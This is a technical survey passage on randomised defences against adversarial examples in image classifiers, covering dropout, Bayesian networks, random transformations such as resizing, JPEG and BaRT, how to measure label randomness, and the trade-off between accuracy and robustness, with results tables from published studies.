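| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The fourth column shows that the impressive results in the third came from a poor attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore it and attack the ordinary network, so an attack on the pruned network should do at least as well. It did much worse, so it missed adversarial examples that existed. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to noisier gradients. Two years later, in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) used a better gradient attack to reduce the defence's accuracy to 0.1% at a limit of 8 levels.

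### Defensive dropout

In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) returned to plain dropout, with separate rates for training and testing. They applied it only to the first of two fully connected layers, which had 200 or 256 units. The designer first picks the training rate that gives the best accuracy, then raises the test rate step by step until accuracy has fallen as far as the application allows.

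Wang and colleagues mainly tested against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, a test-time dropout rate of 0.5 lowered the attack's success from 100% to 13.89% and accuracy by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, with both rates at 0.7, the attack's success fell to 43.33% and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. With activation pruning on the same network, the attack succeeded 77.78% of the time. They attributed the difference to the gradients, which varied much more from one random draw to the next under dropout.

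The attacker knew the dropout rates but computed each gradient on one randomly sampled sub-network instead of averaging over many. The attack also seeks the smallest possible perturbation, so the image tends to end up close to the decision boundary, where dropping a different random set of units often restores the true label. This probably explains why a test-time dropout rate of only 0.1 cut the attack's success rate on MNIST to 24.66%. The success rate would fall much less if the attacker pushed the image slightly further past the boundary.

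In 2019, Wang and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps to increase the error while keeping the perturbation within a fixed limit, so it can use the whole allowance. On CIFAR-10, averaged over several limits, 29.2% of attacks failed against the unprotected network, and 29.6%, 29.6% and 32.6% failed against dropout at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. At an l-infinity limit of 8 levels out of 255, the attack always succeeded against dropout, even though it was targeted, which is harder than causing any error.

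An attacker could switch dropout off and attack the full network, which worked about as well as averaging ten gradients and took far less computation. The explanation in the 2019 paper is that every sub-network derives from the same full one. The paper's own defence instead switches at random between separately trained parts, and it held the attack's success rate to 51.1% at the same limit.

### Disagreement between draws as an alarm

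Test-time dropout also has a statistical interpretation, from Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016). A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. This distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to weights that fit the training data and the designer's prior assumptions. The network predicts by averaging over weights drawn from it. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a particular model, a deep Gaussian process. Running the network with a random set of units dropped is then roughly like using weights drawn from the posterior, and the spread of the outputs over many such runs estimates how uncertain the model is. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout.

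The estimate depends on a setting that the designer chooses. Raising a from 0.2 to 0.5 in a trained network quadruples the variance of the margin, by the formula above, although the network has learned nothing new about the image.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used this uncertainty to detect attacks, not to randomise the label. They ran each image through 50 sub-networks, recorded the class probabilities ŷ from each, and computed

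U(x) = average of ‖ŷ‖² − ‖average of ŷ‖²,

which is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If every sub-network gives the same output, U is 0. If each is fully confident but 70% answer "cat", 20% "fox" and 10% "dog", U is 0.46. They expected adversarial examples to lie where the network is unsure and therefore to score higher than natural images.

They combined U with a measure of how close the network's internal representation of the image was to those of training images in the predicted class. The detector reached an ROC-AUC of 85–93% on standard benchmarks. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

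Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector along with nine others and broke it. In the margin example, an attacker can get past the dropout measure with an adversarial image that has a margin of −2. On that image, 98% of sub-networks agree on the wrong label, so it looks as certain as a natural image with a margin of +2. This requires a larger perturbation. The second measure was no better on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their predicted class than the originals did of theirs, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

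### Bayesian networks as defences

Other researchers went further and argued that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. Their theoretical argument is that, with unlimited data, the gradients of networks drawn from the posterior cancel out on average, so a gradient attacker has no direction to follow. Experimental results seemed to support this. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) reported 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD for networks drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful but slowest way of sampling the posterior, and 93.8% for a faster approximation.

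Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found several errors. The attack averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which turned many gradients into exact zeros. The code also applied softmax twice. With ten classes, the second softmax limits the true class's probability to between about 0.09 and 0.23, so the loss hardly changes with the image. After corrections, accuracy under PGD fell from 97.0% to 2.2% and from 93.8% to 0.07%. Feng and colleagues dispute that these experiments support the theory, but they don't dispute the theory itself.

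They also trained new networks by four methods, including Monte Carlo dropout. Predictions averaged 100 draws, and the attack used 10 draws at each step:

| Network | Clean accuracy | One gradient step | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
| MNIST, dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |

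The l-infinity limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Networks with dropout were no better protected than ordinary ones. This test used averaged predictions, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for single draws, using an attack that relies only on the network's output labels.

Using dropout to detect adversarial images worked little better. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and rejected the most uncertain ones first, then averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejects clean images first 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout scored 22.9% under plain PGD, which isn't designed to evade the detector, and 19.7% when the attack also lowered the uncertainty. Dropout usually assigned less uncertainty to the adversarial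 images than to the clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better on MNIST, scoring 60.2% even under the stronger attack, but it is too slow for networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights.

Attackers can also raise the uncertainty on genuine images so that a detector rejects them. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) did this with a Bayesian network trained on MNIST, and found it easier than lowering the uncertainty on images unlike the training data. Some newer work no longer relies on the Bayesian average alone for robustness. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), for example, trains Bayesian networks on attacked images, and its tests include the two-stage attack of Feng and colleagues.

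## Cropping, resizing and compressing at random

Other defences alter the picture before it reaches the network by cropping, shifting, resizing or compressing it. A person can still tell what the picture shows, but defenders hope the change will destroy the attacker's perturbation. If t is the transformation and θ is its settings, such as the position of a crop, the classifier returns the label f(t(x; θ)).

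The label is random only if the defence draws some part of θ afresh for each query. JPEG compression at a fixed quality may remove a perturbation, but it always turns the same image into the same compressed image, so the classifier remains deterministic. A designer can make the labels random by randomly choosing the compression quality, the region to compress, or the order of compression and other steps for each query.

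### Five transformations, and which of them are random

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs:

| Transformation | What it does | Intended effect on the perturbation | Drawn afresh on each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Takes 30 crops of 90 × 90 pixels, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions | Changes its position and scale, which attacks depend on | Positions of the crops |
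| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds every colour value to 3 bits | Rounds small changes away | Nothing |
| JPEG compression | Compresses at quality 75 out of 100 | Removes small changes | Nothing |
| Total variation minimisation | Discards half the colour values and rebuilds the image from the rest | Smooths away small, local changes | Which values it discards |
| Image quilting | Rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs | Replaces every pixel the attacker touched | Which similar patch it uses, if it has a choice |

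Each crop covers 16% of the picture and can sit in 135 × 135 = 18,225 positions. The defence averages the predictions from 30 crops, so it is a voted classifier, and its label varies much less than a single crop's would.

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a smooth image has little of it and a grainy one has a lot. After discarding half the values, the defence looks for the image z that minimises

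(distance between z and x at the remaining values) + 0.03 × (total variation of z).

The first term keeps z close to the photograph, and the second makes it as smooth as the photograph allows.

Quilting uses a database of a million 5 × 5 patches from the training photographs. For each part of the image, it finds the K most similar patches and picks one at random. With K = 1, it always picks the most similar patch, so quilting is deterministic. Guo and colleagues describe quilting as a randomised defence, but they set K = 1 in their first two experiments and K = 10 only in the later ones.

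*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later defeated all five transformations, and its attacks follow the same division. They had to average over random draws to defeat cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting, but needed only a substitute for the missing gradient to defeat bit-depth reduction and JPEG.

Rounding also preserves much of the effect of a perturbation that changes many thousands of values in a coordinated way, because the average change stays the same. Three bits leave eight possible values, about 36 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If an attacker adds 4 to a colour value, the rounded value usually stays the same, but about one time in nine the addition crosses a rounding threshold and the rounded value changes by 36, so the average change is still 4.

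### How the five did against attackers who did not know about them

The attackers in these experiments had the weights of the network, a 50-layer ResNet, but did not know that a transformation came before it. Guo and colleagues call this a gray-box setting. They ran four gradient attacks: a single-step attack, a ten-step attack, Carlini–Wagner, and DeepFool, which treats the borders between classes as flat and repeatedly steps towards the nearest one. They measured a perturbation by its l2 size divided by the l2 size of the image. For a photograph with typical colour values around 0.5, a value of 0.06 is an l2 size of about 12. The radii in the table of certified accuracies under Gaussian noise are at most 3.

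Without a defence, nearly all the attacks succeeded. An ordinary network given the transformed images labelled 40–60% of attacked images correctly with averaging over crops, and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. None of these defences could have exceeded 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images.

The best results came from networks retrained on transformed images, attacked with perturbations computed on the original network. Quilting then withstood 80–90% of attacks. This was the deterministic version, with K = 1, so randomness can't have contributed. The attackers were also working from the wrong weights. Once they had the retrained networks, accuracy at a size of 0.06 fell well below those levels:

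| Defence | Clean images | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | 65% | 50% | 44% | 45% | 41% |
| Total variation minimisation | 66% | 31% | 41% | 45% | 48% |
| Quilting, K = 10 | 70% | 40% | 33% | 35% | 31% |
| Training on one-step attacks | 80% | 69% | 5% | 2% | 22% |

The last row gives results for a different network, which used no transformation and was trained on adversarial examples from one-step attacks. It did best against the attack it had trained on and poorly against the others.

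JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction were weak defences in this setting. Guo and colleagues inferred that randomness is "particularly crucial" for a strong defence, but I don't think the experiment can support that, because the attackers computed every perturbation on the network alone, without trying to anticipate the transformation, so its predictability made no difference.

### A random size and a random position

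The defence of Xie and colleagues works on 299 × 299 photographs and needs no retraining:

1. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 330 and resize the image to r × r pixels.
2. Place it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.
3. Classify the result.

An image of width r can start at any of 332 − r positions across and as many down, which gives (332 − r)² placements. At r = 299 there are 33² = 1,089 of them, and at r = 330 only 2² = 4. Adding up all 32 sizes gives

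33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528 patterns.

Some of these patterns are more likely than others, because the defence draws the size before the position and some sizes allow fewer placements. If both draws are uniform, each size has a probability of 1 in 32. A particular pattern with r = 299 has a probability of 1 in 34,848, and one with r = 330 has a probability of 1 in 128, which is 272 times as high. About one pair of queries in 1,665 receives the same pattern, compared with one in 12,528 if all patterns were equally likely.

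### From patterns to label probabilities

For each pattern, the base classifier gives the image one definite label. The probability of label k is therefore the total weight of the patterns that produce it:

p_k(x) = sum of w_θ over all patterns θ with f(t(x; θ)) = k,

where w_θ is the probability of drawing pattern θ.

The weights can matter a lot. Suppose an attacker finds a perturbation that works at every placement for sizes 299 to 309 and at none for the larger sizes. It works on 8,734 of the 12,528 patterns, or 70%. But those patterns cover only 11 of the 32 sizes, so a query returns a wrong label 34% of the time, and the majority label is still correct. Anyone who estimates the label probabilities by counting patterns, instead of querying the real defence repeatedly, will get the wrong answer.

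Gaussian noise is continuous, so the label probabilities change smoothly as the image changes, and every label that the base classifier gives to some region of images keeps a probability above zero. With a finite set of patterns, the probabilities change in steps instead. A small enough change to the image normally alters no pattern's label, so every probability stays the same. A slightly larger change can switch a pattern's label, which moves that pattern's whole probability to the new label. A probability can also be exactly 0 or 1. If a perturbation causes a wrong label under every pattern, the defence is wrong on every query and its randomness doesn't help.

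Because the list of patterns is finite, the designer can compute an image's label probabilities exactly by running the network 12,528 times, about an eighth as many runs as Cohen and colleagues used to certify one image. But those probabilities hold only for that image. All the patterns go through the same network, so a tiny perturbation could change the labels for many of them at once, and there is no certificate like the one for Gaussian noise.

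### What Xie and colleagues tested

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested networks had classified correctly, random resizing and padding lowered clean accuracy from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network. Each prediction used a single random draw of size and padding.

Their attackers had the network's weights and came in three versions: one unaware of the defence, one who attacked a single fixed pattern, and one who attacked 21 fixed patterns together, using 500 of the photographs. For the network Inception-v3, accuracy was:

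| Attack | No defence | Attacker unaware | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, 2 levels of 255 | 33% | 65% | 64% | 41% |
| One gradient step, 10 levels of 255 | 33% | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98% | 98% | 81% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 97% | 97% | 63% |

The 21 patterns are fewer than one in 500 of the total, and one of them used a size of 331, which the defence never draws. They still cut accuracy under Carlini–Wagner by a third. The random layers worked better on a network trained on adversarial examples, which had 86% accuracy under the same attack.

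An attacker doesn't need to fool all 12,528 patterns at once, which Xie and colleagues thought impossible. Fooling patterns with more than half the total weight changes the majority label. If each query is labelled from a single draw, fooling patterns with any share of the weight produces wrong labels on that share of queries.

As in the tests of defensive dropout, accuracy is high against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner partly because these attacks stop just past the border between labels. Xie and colleagues found that resizing an image by one pixel, from 330 to 331, restored the right label for 98% of Carlini–Wagner images. In another test, they randomly changed only the brightness, without moving any pixels. Accuracy rose from 0% to 79% under DeepFool and from 0% to 35% under Carlini–Wagner, but only from 33% to 35% under the small one-step attack, which doesn't stop at the border.

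The defence also came second in the defence track of a public contest, according to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The entry combined the random layers with an adversarially trained network. It drew sizes from 310 to 330 and flipped the image half the time, which gave 3,794 × 2 = 7,588 possible patterns. It averaged 30 patterns, so it was a voted classifier. It scored 0.924 over 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone. Every defence faced the same attacks, so the score measures performance against general attacks, not against one built for random resizing.

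*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) points out that Xie and colleagues did not consider an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the transformations. The attacker with 21 patterns came closest. It knew the range of sizes but did not draw new patterns from that range during the attack.

### Compressing each block at a random quality

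JPEG compression converts an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, shrinks the colour channels, and divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It then describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more coarsely. The rounding is coarsest for the fine, high-frequency patterns, because people barely notice them.

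Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *SHIELD* that attacks are not designed to preserve an image's natural mix of frequencies and so tend to add fine detail, which this rounding would remove. Their defence randomly picks a compression quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 for each block. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label.

A 299 × 299 image has 38 × 38 = 1,444 blocks, counting partial ones at the edges, and so about 10⁸⁶⁹ possible combinations of qualities. The labels are still not very random, because each quality applies to about 361 blocks on every draw, give or take 16, so the overall amount of compression hardly changes from one query to the next. The 12,528 patterns of Xie and colleagues move the entire image and may well change the label more often.

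Das and colleagues tested all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attackers had the weights of the original network but neither knew of the compression nor had the retrained networks:

| Defence | Clean images | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Several gradient steps | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
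| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

SHIELD did best against the last two attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 4 levels. Against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, ordinary JPEG at quality 100, which discards almost nothing, recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The perturbations from these two attacks were so small that almost any processing would have worked. Their relative l2 size was 0.0025 or less, compared with the 0.06 that Guo and colleagues used after deliberately enlarging theirs. Das and colleagues chose not to enlarge them because they thought this would defeat the purpose of attacks that minimise the perturbation.

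SHIELD's advantage over plain JPEG could come from the random qualities, the retraining or the vote. One comparison suggests that the random qualities contributed little. Das and colleagues also built a deterministic defence from eight retrained networks, each voting on the image compressed at its own fixed quality. This defence was more accurate than SHIELD on clean images and slightly more accurate against one-step attacks at every perturbation size (59.9% versus 59.3% at 4 levels), but SHIELD needed half as many networks.

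Choosing the JPEG quality at random might still obstruct an attacker who attacks through the compression. Das and colleagues discuss two such attacks, one that uses a smooth approximation of JPEG's rounding and one that ignores the compression when computing gradients, but they ran neither against SHIELD.

### A barrage of transformations

If one random transformation is too weak, a designer can apply several in a row. Sitawarin and colleagues describe the general scheme. For each copy of the image, the defence draws the types of transformation and their order, then decides at random whether to apply each one and how strongly. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed, is the best-known example. It has 25 transformations in ten groups, including JPEG compression, added noise, swirling, zooming, colour shifts, contrast changes, conversion to grey and blurring.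 For each query it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose k of the ten groups at random, and one transformation from each.
2. Draw the settings of each transformation, for example a JPEG quality between 55 and 95.
3. Apply them one after another in random order.
4. Classify the result with a network fine-tuned on images transformed in this way.

The idea was that a perturbation that survives one sequence would fail under another, so no single perturbation would work for most sequences. The team set the strengths by eye, checking that they could still recognise each of ten training images.

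The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of ordered ways to choose k items from n as n!/(n − k)!. For ten groups this is 30,240 at k = 5 and 3,628,800 at k = 10, before counting the choices within each group or the settings. But at k = 10 every group appears on every query, so only the order, the transformation within each group and the settings are random.

BaRT's transformations include several with no usable gradient. The team's white-box attacker replaced these with small networks trained to imitate them and averaged gradients over as many as 40 random draws before each step of PGD. This attacker could defeat every transformation on its own. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the main results on ImageNet, where top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five highest-scoring ones:

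| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues claimed an improvement of up to 24 times over earlier work. This is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%, and it is large mainly because the earlier defence had almost completely failed. BaRT still misclassified nearly two thirds of attacked images and lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points. It did better against targeted attacks, whose success rate fell to 0% with ten transformations.

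These figures are for single draws. Averaging the outputs of 13 draws at k = 5 restored clean accuracy to the ordinary network's level. Top-5 accuracy under attack rose from 55% to 71%, but top-1 accuracy didn't improve.

To explain why the attack failed, the team compared the directions of successive attack steps. The average absolute cosine similarity between them was 0.37 with one transformation and 0.02 with ten, where 1 means the steps lie along the same line and 0 means they are at right angles. The team concluded that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations of transformations. But poor gradient estimates would also make successive steps point in unrelated directions, and Sitawarin and colleagues later found that the imitation networks had given much weaker attacks than exact gradients.

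NVIDIA also presents the computing time needed for an attack as a form of protection, since running all the attacks took almost a year on one of its DGX machines. That total covers hundreds of jobs across a whole research project, and an attacker who wants to fool the classifier on one photograph would need only a small fraction of it.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) note that the BaRT experiments used only ImageNet and included no black-box attacker. The other three teams tested attackers who lacked the exact network, but those attackers computed gradients on a substitute network. None of the four teams tested a decision-based attacker, who would have queried the defended classifier and received its random labels.

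## Measuring how random the labels are and setting the strength

A noise level or dropout rate only roughly indicates how random the labels will be. The same dropout rate can flip many labels in a network with a narrow layer and almost none in one with a wide layer. A designer therefore has to measure the labels' randomness directly, which requires no more access than a decision-based attacker has.

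### Counting labels at one image

For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Send the image n times, with fresh randomness each time, and count how often each label comes back.
2. Divide each count by n to estimate the label probabilities, and compute a binomial confidence interval for each.
3. From the probabilities, compute the accuracy per draw and the chance that two draws disagree.

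The Clopper–Pearson method, which certification uses for its lower bound, also gives two-sided intervals. If 70 of 100 draws return "cat", the 95% interval for the probability of "cat" runs from 0.60 to 0.79. If 7,000 of 10,000 do, it runs from 0.69 to 0.71. Even if all 100 draws return "cat", other labels could have a combined probability of up to 3.6%, and it takes about 1,000 unanimous draws to bring that limit below 0.4%.

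The accuracy per draw is the probability of the true label, averaged over the test images. The chance that two independent draws at the same image disagree is

D = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²),

which is 0.46 for the cat photograph with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Estimated probabilities make D slightly too small on average, and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) corrects this.

Both numbers are necessary. A classifier with 70% accuracy per draw might always be right on 70% of the images and always give the same wrong label on each of the others, so that D is 0 everywhere. It might instead be right 70% of the time on every image, which makes D at least 0.42. An attacker would find these two classifiers very different. Reporting how D varies between images also helps, because a low average can hide a few images with almost arbitrary labels.

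Lucas and colleagues did this counting on a large scale, classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They shuffled the results into groups of n and took the most common label in each group. The same draws therefore give the voted classifier's error rate for any n, without running the network again. This counting also works for attacked images. Sharad and colleagues point out that a fixed set of adversarial examples no longer means much for a randomised classifier, since the same image can be classified correctly on one draw and incorrectly on the next. Each attacked image therefore needs an error rate instead.

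More draws per image don't make up for too few images. Suppose half of 1,000 test images have a 95% chance of getting the true label and half have a 45% chance. The standard error of the average accuracy is 1.4 percentage points with one draw per image and 0.8 with 100 draws, and further draws hardly reduce it. Sitawarin and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 89.0% ± 0.3 from ten runs on the same 1,000 images. That interval covers only the defence's randomness, and the choice of images adds an uncertainty of up to about 2 points.

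### Following the label along a line

Counts at the test images reveal little about the border between classes, where a decision-based attacker works. To measure the randomness there, the designer can draw a straight line from an image of another class to the test image, and estimate the probability of the test image's label at points along it. Let x be the position on the line, with 0 at the other image and 1 at the test image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe the resulting curve with three numbers:

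p(x) = e + (1 − 2e) × S(s(x − z)), where S(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−4v)).

The centre z is the position where p is one half. The slope s controls how sharply the label changes there, and the factor 4 makes s equal to the curve's slope at z when e is 0. The flip rate e is the share of wrong labels that remains however far the image is from the border. A deterministic classifier has e = 0 and an infinite s.

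Label flipping and Gaussian noise affect different numbers. With two classes, a channel that flips 5% of labels gives e = 0.05 and leaves the curve a sharp step. Gaussian noise on the image mainly flattens the slope. If the line has length L and crosses a flat border at right angles, the probability rises from one side to the other like the normal distribution function Φ, whose steepest slope is 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance. Measured in fractions of the line, this becomes

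s = L/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 × L/σ,

so a line of length 2 with σ = 0.25 has a slope of about 3.2. With the border at the middle of that line, the true label has these probabilities:

| Distance inside the true class | 5% label flips | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | Curve with s = 3.2, e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 97.7% | 96.1% |
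| 1 | 95% | 99.997% | 99.8% |

The curve stays within 2 percentage points of the exact values. Flips harm an ordinary user's image as much as an attacker's query near the border, while Gaussian noise mainly affects the attacker's queries. A designer who wants to hinder a decision-based attacker with the least harm to users should therefore aim for a low s and keep e near zero.

The slope also allows comparisons between mechanisms. Solving the formula for σ gives 0.4 × L/s, so a dropout network with a slope of 3.2 on a line of length 2 has labels about as unreliable near the border as those under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. Sampling from the scores also flattens the slope, and doubling the temperature halves s. These comparisons should use the same lines for every defence, because s depends on the line's length and the angle at which it meets the border.

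A few practical problems arise:

- Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images whose colour values differ by 0.3 on average are at least 17 apart. With σ = 0.25, the probability then rises from 10% to 90% within about 4% of the line. A first pass should find this stretch and a second should concentrate on it, for example with 15 points and 200 draws at each.
- With more than two classes, label flips leave the curve further below 1 at one end than above 0 at the other, because the wrong labels are spread over all the other classes. A single e can't fit both ends, so it is better to estimate them separately.
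- The line may pass through a third class, and a defence with few random patterns gives a curve with steps. Neither fits the formula.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the curve for one MNIST digit and one CIFAR-10 photograph and found the expected shape in both, though the CIFAR-10 curves were closer to a sudden step. They say almost all the other images they checked gave similar plots. But they plotted the networks' output probabilities, so their results support the formula directly for sampling from scores and only indirectly for cropping or dropout. Their attack estimates z, s and e from labels alone.

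The centre z shows whether a defence has moved the border or only blurred it. The distance from the test image to the border along the line is (1 − z) × L, which the designer can compare with the same distance for the base classifier. This distance does not measure robustness on its own, because an attacker will look for a direction in which the border is much closer.

### Why accuracy and robustness pull against each other

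Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that training on randomised images, the usual way to recover lost accuracy, undoes the defence. They call a classifier invariant if each image's label stays the same for every random draw and matches the label it would get without the defence. Randomness therefore has no effect on the labels of a perfectly invariant classifier. Training on randomised images makes a network more invariant, so it should also make the defence weaker.

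They illustrate this with an example in which each "image" is a single number x. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and x follows a normal distribution with variance 1 centred on its class label. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker can move any point by up to 0.5.

Without a defence, a point is correct with probability Φ(1) = 0.841. It stays correct under attack only if it starts more than 0.5 from the border, which happens with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.691. Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified points that stay correct, which here is 0.691/0.841 = 0.822.

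The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance 1. The mean is 1 rather than 0 because real transformations shift images as well as scatter them. The two classes now have centres at 0 and 2 and a variance of 2, but the border is still at 0. The classifier therefore labels points of class −1 correctly only half the time and points of class +1 correctly 92.1% of the time. Retraining moves the border to 1, halfway between the new centres. Voting over many draws then cancels the noise and gives back the original classifier.

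| Classifier | Correct before the attack | Still correct under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |
| With noise | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| With noise, retrained | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| With noise, retrained, voted | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |

Robust accuracy rises when the designer adds noise, then falls back to its starting value as the designer recovers accuracy. The share of all points that are correct under attack (middle column) moves the other way, and the noise lowers it from 69% to 61%. The attacker overturns fewer points (10% of the total instead of 15%) because the noise has already made the classifier wrong on another 13%, and robust accuracy leaves those points out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this "robustness" results from errors that the defence introduces.

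The retrained classifier has its border at x = 0 with or without voting, the same place as the undefended classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between noise levels should give a probabilistic classifier the same score as its majority classifier. By that standard too, the retrained defence gains nothing.

Gao and colleagues generalise the example in a theorem. It lets the designer put the border anywhere, gives the noise a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and lets the attacker move points by up to 1. They measure invariance as the probability that the defended classifier agrees with the undefended one. As the border moves towards its best position, invariance and clean accuracy strictly increase and robust accuracy strictly decreases. Voting raises invariance and clean accuracy further and lowers robust accuracy further.

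The theorem is weaker than it sounds. With a perturbation of 1, exactly half of all points stay correct under attack, wherever the border is and however many draws the classifier votes over. Robust accuracy is then 0.5 divided by clean accuracy, so it falls whenever clean accuracy rises. The theorem shows that this defence brings no net increase in the number of points that stay correct under attack, but it can't show that greater invariance lets the attacker overturn points that would otherwise have stayed correct.

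In the example, noise can help against a stronger attacker. With a perturbation of 1.5, 31% of points are still classified correctly without a defence, and 36% with noise and retraining. Random labels bring the chance of a correct answer closer to one half, which helps only on points that the attacker would otherwise usually get misclassified. Voting removes this gain too.

### The trade-off in image classifiers

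Gao and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a 34-layer network with 96.9% accuracy. They attacked each defence before and after fine-tuning the network on randomised images, using a 200-step gradient attack with an l-infinity limit of 8 levels out of 255. For each prediction, they took the majority vote over 500 draws.

The first defence combined up to six of BaRT's transformations: added noise, two kinds of blur, swirling, rounding of colour values, and random deletion of frequencies. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Stopping the fine-tuning early didn't help, because much of the robustness disappeared before the network had recovered most of its accuracy.

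The second defence was Gaussian noise with σ from 0.1 to 0.5. At σ of 0.3 or more, a targeted attack almost never worked before fine-tuning but was much more successful afterwards. The paper's appendix, which *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* includes for the details, gives exact figures for a similar targeted attack on CIFAR-10:

| σ | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after |
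|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.0 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The networks that resisted the attack best were barely more accurate than guessing, which would score 10%. A network that can no longer recognise images is probably also hard to steer towards a chosen label, but it is too inaccurate to use. Fine-tuning changes accuracy and invariance together, so these experiments can't separate their effects. They do show that robustness measured before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of the finished system's robustness. Among the fine-tuned networks, stronger noise still reduced the attack's success, but it also lowered accuracy considerably.

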